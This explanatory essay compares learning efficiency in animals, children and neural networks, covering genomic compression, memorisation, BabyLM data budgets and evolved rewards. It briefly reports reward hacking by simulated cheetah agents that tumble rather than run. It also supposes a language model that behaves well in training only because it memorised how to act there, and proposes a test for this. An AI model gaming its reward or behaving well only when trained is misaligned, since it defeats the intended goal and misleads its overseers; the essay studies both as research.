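Anthony Zador's *A critique of pure learning* (2019) makes the best-known argument that a small genome is useful. It begins with what animals can do before they have had time to learn. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups fostered by the other species still dig the burrows of their biological parents. Some of the wiring for such behaviour must therefore be innate, but a mammal's genome is too small to hold a wiring diagram of its brain. It has to contain wiring rules instead, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which can specify a grid of any size.

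Zador calls this the genomic bottleneck and proposes that it works as a regulariser, a constraint that discourages a learner from fitting accidents in its data. A rule compact enough to fit in the genome has to apply to many connections at once. Animals learn the details during their lifetimes. For example, rats are born with the tendency to form maps of space, but have to learn each particular place.

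Shuvaev, Zador and two colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks. They used a small "genomic" network to generate the weights of a large one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, loosely like the molecules on a real neuron's surface. The genomic network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. In each round, the large network trains on its task for a while, and the genomic network then learns to approximate the resulting weights. The large network starts the next round from that approximation. After many rounds, the researchers measured how well a freshly generated network performed before any training.

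| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before practice | Accuracy when fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photos in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on each of these tasks. On the video game BeamRider, almost all of the trained performance survived 3,500-fold compression.

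So a short description can specify a capable network, but results were mixed on whether it specifies a more general one. Starting from the compressed digit network made learning to recognise clothing slightly slower than starting from random weights, but compressed weights from the photo task helped with house numbers. With only the first layer transferred, the network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 with uncompressed weights. Transferring the last two layers slowed learning. Presumably the early layers hold features such as edge detectors, which are useful for any image, and the late ones hold facts about the photo task's ten categories.

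The result most relevant to goals came from a simulated cheetah rewarded for running fast. Networks trained from random weights often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs, which Shuvaev and colleagues describe as reward hacking. Networks compressed 4.9-fold ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, the compressed networks also adapted faster, since they had no tumbling to unlearn. These results fit Zador's argument, but the learning curves come from four runs, and 4.9-fold compression is very mild compared with the 500,000-fold gap between the cortex and the genome. The compressed networks had also gone through the alternating training, which may have discouraged odd solutions by itself.

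Both loops also used gradients, and the genomic network learned directly from the trained weights, which in biology would mean inheriting what a parent had learned. The experiment therefore provides evidence about small descriptions, but hardly any about natural selection as a way of finding them.

### Spare room doesn't prevent generalising

Some of Morris and colleagues' results seem to support the popular inference. When they trained models on web text with duplicates removed, the models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. Performance on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached that limit, then improved rapidly beyond it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room to store examples separately has to share information between them, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

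Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that a model can generalise even when it has room to memorise its training data. They trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the training set had 6,328 examples. Memorising the answers as if they were random would take about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters at the 0.785 bits per parameter they measured for these networks. Models with more capacity than this still generalised immediately. Only considerably larger ones memorised the training set first and learned the rule later, a delay called grokking.

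Song and Ye explain this as a race. Their fitted formula for the number of passes a network needs to memorise random answers is

$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 12\,e^{11.1f}$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Filling half takes about 3,100 passes, and filling a tenth takes 37. A small network with room for the answers can therefore find the rule before it finishes memorising, whereas a large one memorises so quickly that the rule comes second. The point at which memorising became faster predicted the start of grokking only roughly, and the task has one neat rule to find, unlike most of language. Still, the experiment separates what a network has room for from what gradient descent reaches first.

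At the other extreme, large language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text. Morris and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 was trained on about 7 terabytes of text and that the 8-billion-parameter version could memorise 3.6 gigabytes of it, or about one part in 2,000. Gradient descent at this scale therefore has its own bottleneck, between the data and the weights.

### Why rare cases need memorising

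The inference also assumes that memorising is a poor substitute for learning. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proves that for some kinds of data a learner has to memorise to be accurate. He defines memorisation by asking what would happen if one example were missing:

$$\text{mem}_i = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

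If a classifier labels a photo of an unusual bird correctly 95% of the time when the photo was in its training set and 20% of the time when it wasn't, its memorisation score for that photo is the difference, 0.75. A classifier can get a high score without storing the photo itself, because it only has to store the label.

Feldman's argument applies to long-tailed data, in which a few kinds of thing are common and many are rare. Some kinds will appear in the training set exactly once. Memorising the label of such an example will help later if its kind is merely uncommon, and does little harm if the example is an outlier that never recurs. One example isn't enough to tell which, so the best policy is to memorise the label in either case.

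A learner that fails to fit rare examples can make many more errors. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 kinds of thing and 50,000 training examples, where the frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the tenth most common kind is a tenth as common as the first. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. The best possible learner has an error rate of around 15%, and a learner that fails to fit these single examples has a rate about 7 percentage points higher.

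Some practical evidence also suggests that memorisation improves accuracy. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect a model, so the model can't memorise individual labels. Feldman cites a comparison in which private training reduced accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%, though it also adds noise, which probably accounts for some of the loss. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far theoretical results such as Feldman's extend to more typical datasets. Memorising a mislabelled example can also be harmful when the training set has plenty of correct examples of the same kind, as Feldman's theory predicts.

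A genome has the same problem with rare cases and less room to store them. An animal can inherit a fear as specific as that of fox odour, because foxes killed its ancestors for a very long time, but it has to learn where this year's fruit trees are. Brains store what the genome can't, and they memorise a great deal, including faces, routes, songs and thousands of irregular words. Comparing a genome with a model's weights therefore makes evolution's products look more purely general than they are. If the genome corresponds to the training code, as in Byrnes's matching, the weights should be compared with an adult's synapses.

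### Recitation, facts and logic in one model

A model that can store only one part in 2,000 of its training data could still memorise a few things perfectly. For *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models hadn't memorised most of the books, in whole or in part, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word. Commercial models have also memorised long parts of books, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026).

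These findings are consistent with the capacity estimates. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model can hold $2.5\times10^{11}$ bits. A novel of 100,000 tokens, at 3 bits each, takes 300,000 bits, about a millionth of that. Repetition strongly affects what the model keeps. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduced more of their training text when the text had more duplicates, the model was larger or the prompt was longer. Famous books are copied and quoted many times online. When Morris and colleagues trained models on large datasets without duplicates, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so those completions came from generalisation.

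A model can memorise more of the repeated material without getting worse at questions it hasn't seen. *Memory Dial* (2026) describes a training method with an adjustable pressure to memorise. Increasing that pressure in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, raised accuracy on repeated examples and barely changed accuracy on unseen questions.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, went further and partly separated the two abilities inside one model. They measured how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in different directions, averaged over many texts. Directions that matter for many texts are steep. A direction that matters for only one memorised passage is nearly flat on average, because moving the weights that way barely changes the error on other texts. They then removed the flattest directions from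 three layers of OLMo 2 7B and tested the edited model.

| Ability | Share of original performance remaining |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit almost eliminated recitation but hardly affected logic. The tasks in the middle rows can't be sorted simply into memorising and generalising. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorised its sums or whether exact calculation needs narrowly specialised weights. The edited model retained common facts well, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Those are rare cases in Feldman's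 sense, and losing them reduces what the model knows.

The same mixture could matter for learned goals, because weights have room for both a general rule and many exceptions tied to particular situations. A model might therefore behave well in training partly because it has memorised how to act there. A genome has much less room for such exceptions. One could test for this memorisation by applying Merullo and colleagues' edit to a model that refuses harmful requests, removing the narrowly used directions and checking which requests it still refuses.

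## How much language a child and a language model need

A large language model trains on thousands of times more text than its weights can store, and about 100,000 times more language than a child hears by early adolescence. Researchers call the second difference the data gap. This gap is a common reason for thinking that brains have something gradient descent lacks, but its size depends heavily on what counts as data and what the learner must be able to do by the end.

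### Words heard and words trained on

Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, start from 2 to 7 million words heard a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, and round up to 100 million. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) uses 13,000 words a day, or 57 million by 12 if the rate stays constant. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 a day, or 131 million by 12. Individual children differ more than these averages do. The psychologist Michael Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, puts the range at 100,000 to a million words a month.

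At 1.3 tokens per word, the conversion in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the ratio for Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens is

$$\frac{15\times10^{12}/1.3}{10^{8}}\approx 115{,}000$$

The ratio of the model's language input to the child's falls to 58,000 for a child who hears 200 million words and rises to 230,000 for one who hears 50 million. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* converts the 9 trillion tokens used to train a smaller Llama model into 821,250 years of listening.

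### Adding sight, touch and action

Speech is a small part of what reaches a child's brain. A common estimate is that one human retina sends about 10 million bits per second. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so it seems reasonable to count only one. A child who is awake for 13 hours a day until the age of 12 then receives

$$2\times10^{8}\ \text{s}\times10^{7}\ \text{bits/s}=2\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

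Llama 3's tokens, at 17 bits each, come to $2.6\times10^{14}$ bits. By this measure the child has received eight times as much data as the model, rather than a hundred-thousandth as much. Including touch barely changes the child's total, because the skin has only about one touch fibre for every ten fibres in the optic nerves.

But most of what the eye sends repeats what it sent a moment earlier. If only one bit in a thousand were new, and each token counted as the 3 bits a good model needs to encode it, the model would again have received more information than the child, by about 22 to 1. Nobody has a reliable figure for how far a child's visual experience can be compressed, so we can conclude little from the total in bits. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight is probably not the main reason children need so few words.

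A child's own actions add few bits, but they can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. Suppose a child wants to know, to within a thousandth of a toy's length, how far the toy can stick out over the edge of a table before it falls. The child can find out in ten tries by always testing the middle of the remaining range. Someone who only watches toys land in random positions needs about 2,000 observations to be as precise. It is unclear how much of language learning works this way. A child can point at something and ask its name, but can't easily test how the past tense works.

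### Models on a child's budget

In BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The organisers supply a collection of text, but entrants can use their own. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia, with the rest from conversations. Early entrants improved their results by repeating the same text many times, so since 2025 the organisers have also limited the total number of words a model sees in training, counting repeats, to a billion in the main track and 100 million in the smaller one. This usually means ten passes through the text.

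In the first round, the winners scored higher on the competition's tests than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of tokens. The comparison somewhat favours the small models, because for some tests entrants first train them further on labelled examples, which don't count towards the word limit.

The 2025 winners mostly changed what the model had to predict. Simple Diffusion learned to restore passages with varying numbers of words hidden. AMLM hid the words that the model predicted least accurately. Both competed against an ordinary GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, which combines guessing hidden words with predicting the next word.

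| Average score on language tasks | 100 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 55.4 | 49.1 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 63.0 | 57.3 |
| 2025 winner | 58.4 (Simple Diffusion) | 58.3 (AMLM) |

The previous year's winner still led the main track. The organisers gave separate awards for resembling people, for example in which words a model gives low probability or how it inflects invented words. CLASS-IT, which was trained further on instructions and responses, won this award in the main track, and MoEP, which divides its work among specialised sub-networks, won it in the smaller track. Many entrants ordered their text from easy to hard, but this again helped less than changing the architecture or the prediction task.

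Charpentier and colleagues also compared the entries with people and with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, some entries trained on 100 million words did about as well as Llama. On GLUE, a set of tasks that includes drawing inferences and recognising paraphrases, all the entries did worse than both Llama and people. Another team found that models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, such as the rule that remarks should be relevant.

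The 2026 round kept both word limits and added a track in which entrants divide 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) also merged the image and teacher-feedback tracks into the main ones, because the merged tracks had attracted few entries and produced no better results. By July, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) had scored 71.2% on BLiMP with 10 million words and only 12 million parameters. A model described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) scored 72.3%, which placed it eighth of 127 entries on that test but in the middle of the overall ranking. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports on a separate Chinese competition with 18 teams, in which one of the top entries learned to predict the pronunciation of characters as well as hidden words, and made 60 passes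 through its data.

For comparison, *Reading Without a Reader* reports that Pythia-160m, an open model with an ordinary design, scored 74.4% on BLiMP after training on about 230 billion words. The two groups may have used slightly different versions of the test, but Pythia-160m scored only slightly higher after training on 23,000 times as much text.

Models trained on this little text do worse on world knowledge than on grammar. On EWoK, which tests common sense about people and objects, the highest score in the 100-million-word track when *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* appeared was 59.5%, and guessing gives 50%. *Baby Scale* (2026) found the same split in models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard between 6 and 36 months. More data improved their grammar at an acceptable rate, but their grasp of meaning and world knowledge improved more slowly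 than in models trained on synthetic text. Gradient descent can therefore learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, and any advantage children have must lie mostly outside grammar.

### Children speed up

Frank found one such advantage. He modelled the age at which 1,841 children began to say particular words, using checklists that parents had filled in repeatedly between 8 and 36 months. The children were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model the odds that a child says a given word grow as a power of age $t$:

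$$\frac{P}{1-P}\propto t^{\kappa}$$

If each word heard counted equally throughout childhood, $\kappa$ would be 1, and a word that 5% of children say at 18 months would be one that only 7% say at 24 months. The fitted values of $\kappa$ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6, 53% of children would say the word at 24 months. A preschooler can repeat "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo, without the thousands of hearings a toddler may need before saying "book".

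Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. Their $\kappa$ stayed close to 1, both within a training run and across models trained on increasing amounts of data. The measurements for children and models aren't quite alike, since a parent's checklist also reflects how well a child can pronounce words. Frank also relies on a statistical fit and has no experiment that changes the proposed cause.

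The acceleration is evidence against the simple theory that babies are born knowing a great deal about language, because such knowledge should help most at the start, when children are slowest. But inherited traits can also help later, as the brain matures and its memory and processing speed improve. Children may also speed up by using words they know to work out new ones. Simplified speech is a less likely cause, because parents don't usually adjust their language closely to a child's level.

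### A head start from evolution

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, discussed this explanation with Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025). He thinks evolution gave people a lot of help with vision, hearing and movement, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years, but probably not with language, mathematics or programming. He concludes that people may simply have a better way of learning.

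Some arithmetic supports him on language. If people have been talking for 250,000 years, they have done so for 10,000 generations. In Hledík and colleagues' illustration, selection adds 600 bits to the genome per generation. At that rate, the genome could have gained at most 6 million bits, or 750 kilobytes, for language. A child's 100 million words contain about 65 times as much information. Evolution can't have supplied a vocabulary, but 750 kilobytes could describe a lot of useful biases, and language also draws on much older abilities.

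Reading, driving and mathematics are better tests because they are so recent. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and most people's ancestors couldn't read until the last few centuries. Sutskever, crediting the AI researcher Yann LeCun, says teenagers learn to drive in about ten hours. But a 16-year-old has already spent some 76,000 waking hours seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, so those ten hours look more like fine-tuning than learning from nothing. Sutskever partly anticipates this objection. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time at home and seen little variety. But he grants that evolution could explain this too, since recognising cars depends on vision.

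Reading takes children years of instruction and builds on speech they already understand. Mathematics probably depends on an inherited sense of quantity and then on thousands of hours of school. People don't learn any of the three quickly from a blank start, so these skills are weaker evidence for a better learning algorithm than Sutskever suggests. They do show that whatever evolution supplied is general enough to help with skills it never selected for.

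To distinguish an inherited head start from a better learning algorithm, researchers could give people and models equal preparation and test them on increasingly unfamiliar tasks. A head start should help less as the tasks depart from anything our ancestors did, whereas a better algorithm should help as much with an invented symbol system as with faces. Researchers could also give a network the head start and see whether it can then learn language from as few words as a child hears. In Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments, compressed starting weights sped up learning on some new tasks and slowed it on others, so the content of the head start matters.

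Evolution may also have supplied a sense of whether things are going well. Sutskever describes a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles and speak well, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. In reinforcement learning, a value function plays a similar role by estimating the eventual outcome. A chess player who loses a piece can learn from the mistake before the game ends. Sutskever suspects that emotions shape the human value function in ways evolution fixed, and that this function lets a learner driver tell, without a teacher's score, that the last turn went badly.

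### A better learning algorithm

Sutskever's main claim is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and is likely to have the better career. Sutskever thinks a principle is missing but won't describe it. He doesn't think it is the value function, which he says only makes learning faster.

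Andrej Karpathy suggested in his interview with Patel that children may need less language than models because people have weak memories, which force them to look for general patterns. A model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice, which no person could do after one reading. Patel added that young children are the best learners of languages and remember almost nothing of their early years. Karpathy would like to strip models down to a "cognitive core" of perhaps a billion parameters that reasons well and looks up facts.

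The evidence for this is mixed. When Merullo and colleagues removed most of a model's ability to recite text, its logical reasoning stayed about the same, though it should have improved if memorised text had been hindering it. But they edited a finished model, and one that had never memorised so much might have learned differently. Feldman's proof also implies that a learner with a poor memory will do worse on rare cases, which make up much of language.

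Karpathy's other suggestion is that after reading a book, people think it over, argue about it with friends and fit it into what they already know, whereas pretraining only predicts the next token. A model could be trained on its own reflections on each chapter, but in Karpathy's experience these reflections are all much the same, and training on too many of them makes the model worse.

A child's brain also appears to do far more computation per word than a language model does in training. At Cotra's figure of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, a brain performs about $4\times10^{23}$ FLOP in 12 years, or $4\times10^{15}$ for every word heard. Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took about $5\times10^{11}$ FLOP per word, some 7,000 times less. The brain uses most of its computation for things other than language, and Cotra's figure could be wrong by several orders of magnitude, but a child may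 well need fewer words partly because the brain does more computation on each one. Sutskever raises the same possibility when he says that neurons might compute more than we think.

If so, models should improve with more computation per word. The BabyLM results conflict. In 2024, entries that used more computation did better. In 2025, when the number of passes through the data was limited, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between computation and performance in either text-only track. A decisive test would hold the data and the starting weights fixed and change only the learning rule. If a model starting from random weights reached a 12-year-old's understanding of language from 100 million words, that would show that no inherited knowledge is necessary.

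### Trying things and seeing what happens

In *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that animals don't learn from examples of what they should do. Nobody shows an infant the correct way to wave its arms or move its eyes, he says. It learns by predicting what will happen and by trial and error. In his view, language models copy what people have written, so they learn what a person would say but not what would happen in response. He also denies that gradient descent favours solutions that generalise. When several solutions fit the training data, he says, researchers adjust the system until they happen to find one that generalises.

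Patel objected that children imitate their parents' speech, and that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. Sutton accepted that culture spreads through imitation but called it "a small thing on top of" trial and error. Language is part of culture, so his account explains a squirrel's learning better than it explains how a child learns 10,000 words. Karpathy holds nearly the opposite view. He thinks people use reinforcement learning mainly for motor skills such as throwing, and hardly at all for solving problems. He also thinks much of what looks like learning in young animals, such as a newborn zebra running within minutes, is the brain maturing.

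The BabyLM results also count against Sutton's view on grammar, since models learn most of it passively, but they don't show that children do. The competition's attempts to add action have also been poor imitations of childhood. In the 2025 entry that won among those with a teacher, the small model wrote endings to stories and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. None of the entries with a teacher beat the best text-only models. Adding captioned photographs didn't help either, which *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) attributes to the difficulty of combining images with text in current designs.

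A better experiment would pair two learners with the same algorithm and the same starting point. One chooses what to look at, touch and ask about, and the other receives a recording of the same experience. Any advantage for the first must come from choosing. If both do well, the data a child gathers is valuable even to a passive learner. If both do badly, the brain explains why children need less language. Researchers have begun the passive half by training models on recordings of children's lives, but so far they have mostly used transcripts, which leave out nearly everything the child was doing.

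Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

### Learning from a prompt

All three men were talking mainly about training, but a trained model learns much faster from its prompt than it did in training. It can use an invented word correctly after one definition, as a preschooler can with "ibex". In the Karpathy interview, Patel calculated that Llama 3's weights have room for about 0.07 bits per training token, while its working memory takes up 320 kilobytes per token in the prompt, 35 million times as much. This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning, because a token carries far less than 320 kilobytes of information. Still, the larger memory per token helps explain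 why a model answers questions about a chapter so much better when the chapter is in its prompt.

Language models need a lot of training text before they can reliably learn in context. Charpentier and colleagues found that 100 million words were too few, and they cite earlier work in which the circuits for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In words, that is at least 19 times what a child receives. Children can learn in context after far less language, which Frank lists among the reasons their learning might accelerate when a small model's doesn't.

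A prompt is also short. A million tokens is about 770,000 words, which a child who hears 30,000 words a day would hear in about 26 days. Karpathy thinks that people move each day's experience into long-term memory during sleep, and that models have no equivalent. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger thezvi replies that everything could in theory go into the context window, and that developers have so far made little effort to do better.

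A model's skill at a task doesn't show how efficiently it learned the task. Patel pressed Sutton on the gold-medal scores that models had achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Two Chinese companies have since announced perfect scores on the 2026 papers, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The problems were new, so the models must generalise well within mathematics, but they had trained on far more mathematics than any teenage contestant could read. Sutskever agreed that models beat the average person at mathematics and coding, but said that people are better at learning.

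### Which comparison is fair

For learning a first language, the fairest comparison is between a child and a model trained on the same number of words. Both start with no vocabulary and end with lasting changes in their connections. The ratio of 115,000 covers more than first-language learning, because Llama 3's training text also includes law, chemistry, programming and many other languages. As Sutskever says, a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it more deeply. The data each needs for grammar alone may differ by only a small factor. The factor is clearly larger for common sense and conversation, but no one has measured it.

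The best way to compare how quickly people and language models pick up a new skill is to compare a person's learning with what a model learns from a prompt. The person should be an adult, or at least a fluent child, because the model brings all of its pretraining to the task. People then have no obvious advantage on a short, well-described task, but they do over months on a job, when what they have learned no longer fits in a prompt.

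The worst comparison is between a training run and the whole human species. If each of the 100 billion people who have ever lived had heard 100 million words, humanity would have heard $10^{19}$ words, nearly a million times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. But none of those words entered the genome, so every child had to learn language from the beginning.

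## Simulated creatures that evolve their own rewards

What an animal learns can affect which genomes spread, even though it isn't written into them. An animal that can learn a useful skill tends to leave more offspring than one that can't, and those offspring inherit the genes that made the learning possible. Researchers have mostly studied this in small computer simulations, where they can also see exactly which situations a creature finds rewarding.

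### A needle in a haystack

Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms whose brains had 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. The gene could put the connection in (1), leave it out (0) or install a switch for the organism to set by learning (?). Only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) combinations of connections improved an organism's chance of reproducing. The others gave no advantage, so selection had no partial successes to build on.

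The population had 1,000 organisms. At the start, half of all genes were ?, a quarter were 1 and a quarter were 0. Each organism tried up to 1,000 random settings of its switches and stopped if it found the right one. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, give the fitness of an organism that succeeds on try $g$ as

$$w = 1 + 19\left(1-\frac{g}{1000}\right)$$

An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 connections right has a fitness of 20.

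A single wrong gene makes success impossible, and only about three of the first 1,000 organisms have none. Each of those three typically has 13 switches, which can be set in 8,192 ways. Allowing for variation in the number of switches, each has about one chance in six of finding the right settings during its life. So an organism succeeds about once every two generations, and it is then roughly ten times as likely as its neighbours to become a parent. If every gene were simply 1 or 0 at random, a population of this size would produce the right genome about once in 1,000 generations, and mating would usually break it up.

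Within about 20 generations the wrong genes had disappeared, according to the summary in Houghton (2024), *Cooperation as well as learning*. About 45% of the remaining genes were ? and 55% were 1. The simulation had used some 20,000 organisms by then, far fewer than a million, and it never copied anything an organism had learned into its genes. When learning guides evolution in this way, it is called the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. In its full form, a trait that animals once had to learn eventually becomes innate.

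That last step is much slower. An organism with five switches left needs 32 tries on average, which gives it a fitness of 19.4, compared with 20 for an organism with none left, so replacing the remaining switches brings little advantage. Fontanari and Santos argue that the original experiment showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. They ran the simulation until all the genomes were identical. The right combination became fully innate in 16.7% of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimate that without learning this would happen in about one run in ten million.

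The right combination was most likely to become innate when organisms had about 256 tries. With many more, learning is so easy that being born with the answer hardly matters. Keesing and Stork (1990), in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, had found a similar effect in pattern-recognition networks, where the genes evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning.

It's unclear how often the effect matters in nature. Hinton and Nowlan concede that it is of little interest if useful traits can evolve through a series of small improvements, and Fontanari and Santos doubt that many all-or-nothing traits exist. But the method works on larger networks. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018), from Google DeepMind, describes evolving the starting weights and learning settings of deep networks so that they could learn new tasks from a few examples. *Evolution imposes an inductive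 bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes the process as two loops, in which evolution sets where learning starts and the results of learning determine fitness.

Hinton and Nowlan note in a footnote that an organism that stops guessing when it finds the right combination must be able to recognise success, so that ability has to evolve before learning can help. They built the ability into their own simulated organisms. They also suggest that some traits that are now innate "were once behavioral goals of the organism's ancestors".

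### Inherited judgements

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, let the ability to recognise success evolve too. Their creatures lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and each inherited two neural networks. The evaluation network scored every situation, and its weights stayed fixed throughout the creature's life. The action network chose the creature's moves, and learning adjusted its weights. When the score rose after a move, the creature became more likely to repeat it in similar situations, and when the score fell, the creature became less likely to do so. A creature whose evaluation network gave high scores to being near food would learn to approach food.

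The simulated creatures reproduced if they had enough energy and died if they starved or met a predator, without anyone specifying a fitness function. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) report in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* that populations with both evolution and learning lasted longest before dying out. Populations with learning alone lasted almost as long, while those with evolution alone died out much sooner.

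The original study did not report how much its results varied and left out many of its settings. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 populations under each condition, for up to 2,000 steps.

| Condition | Mean survival (steps) | Populations alive at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
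| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12.0 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 8.7 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3 |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 2.3 |

The three main conditions ranked in the same order as in the original. But adding evolution to learning extended survival by only 6%, and evolution alone did worse than moving at random. The most likely reason is that most populations died out before selection could have achieved much. The design of the creatures' brains mattered more than evolution did. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced both networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, creatures with learning alone survived for 1,149 steps, longer than the network-based creatures with both learning and evolution.

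In much longer runs, Ackley and Littman found that the genes for judging food were at first similar across the population, while the genes for the action network's starting weights varied. Creatures still had to learn to approach food, so they needed a reliable judgement to learn from. Later, the action genes became uniform and the judgement genes began to vary. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as the Baldwin effect, reasoning that once creatures were born approaching food, it mattered less whether they also judged it to be good.

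This makes a creature's goal hard to identify. A creature from a late generation walks towards food much as its ancestors learned to, so its behaviour suggests that food is its goal, but its evaluation network might give food a low score. This mismatch could stay hidden for as long as the inherited behaviour works. If a new kind of food appeared that the creature didn't approach by instinct, the faulty evaluation could prevent it from learning to eat that food. Mitchell and Forrest cautioned that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength, and the 2026 runs were too short to settle the matter.

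### The best reward for a limited learner

Ackley and Littman watched which judgements evolved. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward would be best for a creature to inherit. Their definition has four ingredients: a learning agent $A$, a set of possible reward functions $R_A$, a range of environments and a fitness function $F$. The agent lives in an environment $E$ and learns from reward $r$, which produces a life history $h$. The optimal reward is the one whose histories have the highest expected fitness:

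$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r\in R_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h_{A,r,E})\big]$$

The agent learns only from $r$ and never sees $F$. The definition does not require $r$ to resemble $F$, and the best $r$ can depend on how the agent learns.

Their first test was a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained one unit of fitness for each step on which it wasn't hungry, and eating kept hunger away for one step. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, thirst had a 10% chance of returning at each step. The locations of the food and water changed from one agent's life to the next, so each agent had to learn where to go.

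Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A reward based on both hunger and thirst produced more fitness over a life of 75,000 steps than any reward based on hunger alone. Crucially, it scored being both hungry and thirsty 0.04 lower than being only hungry. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalised thirst, but the size of the penalty had to be about right. Some rewards made relief from thirst so attractive that agents kept drinking and seldom ate.

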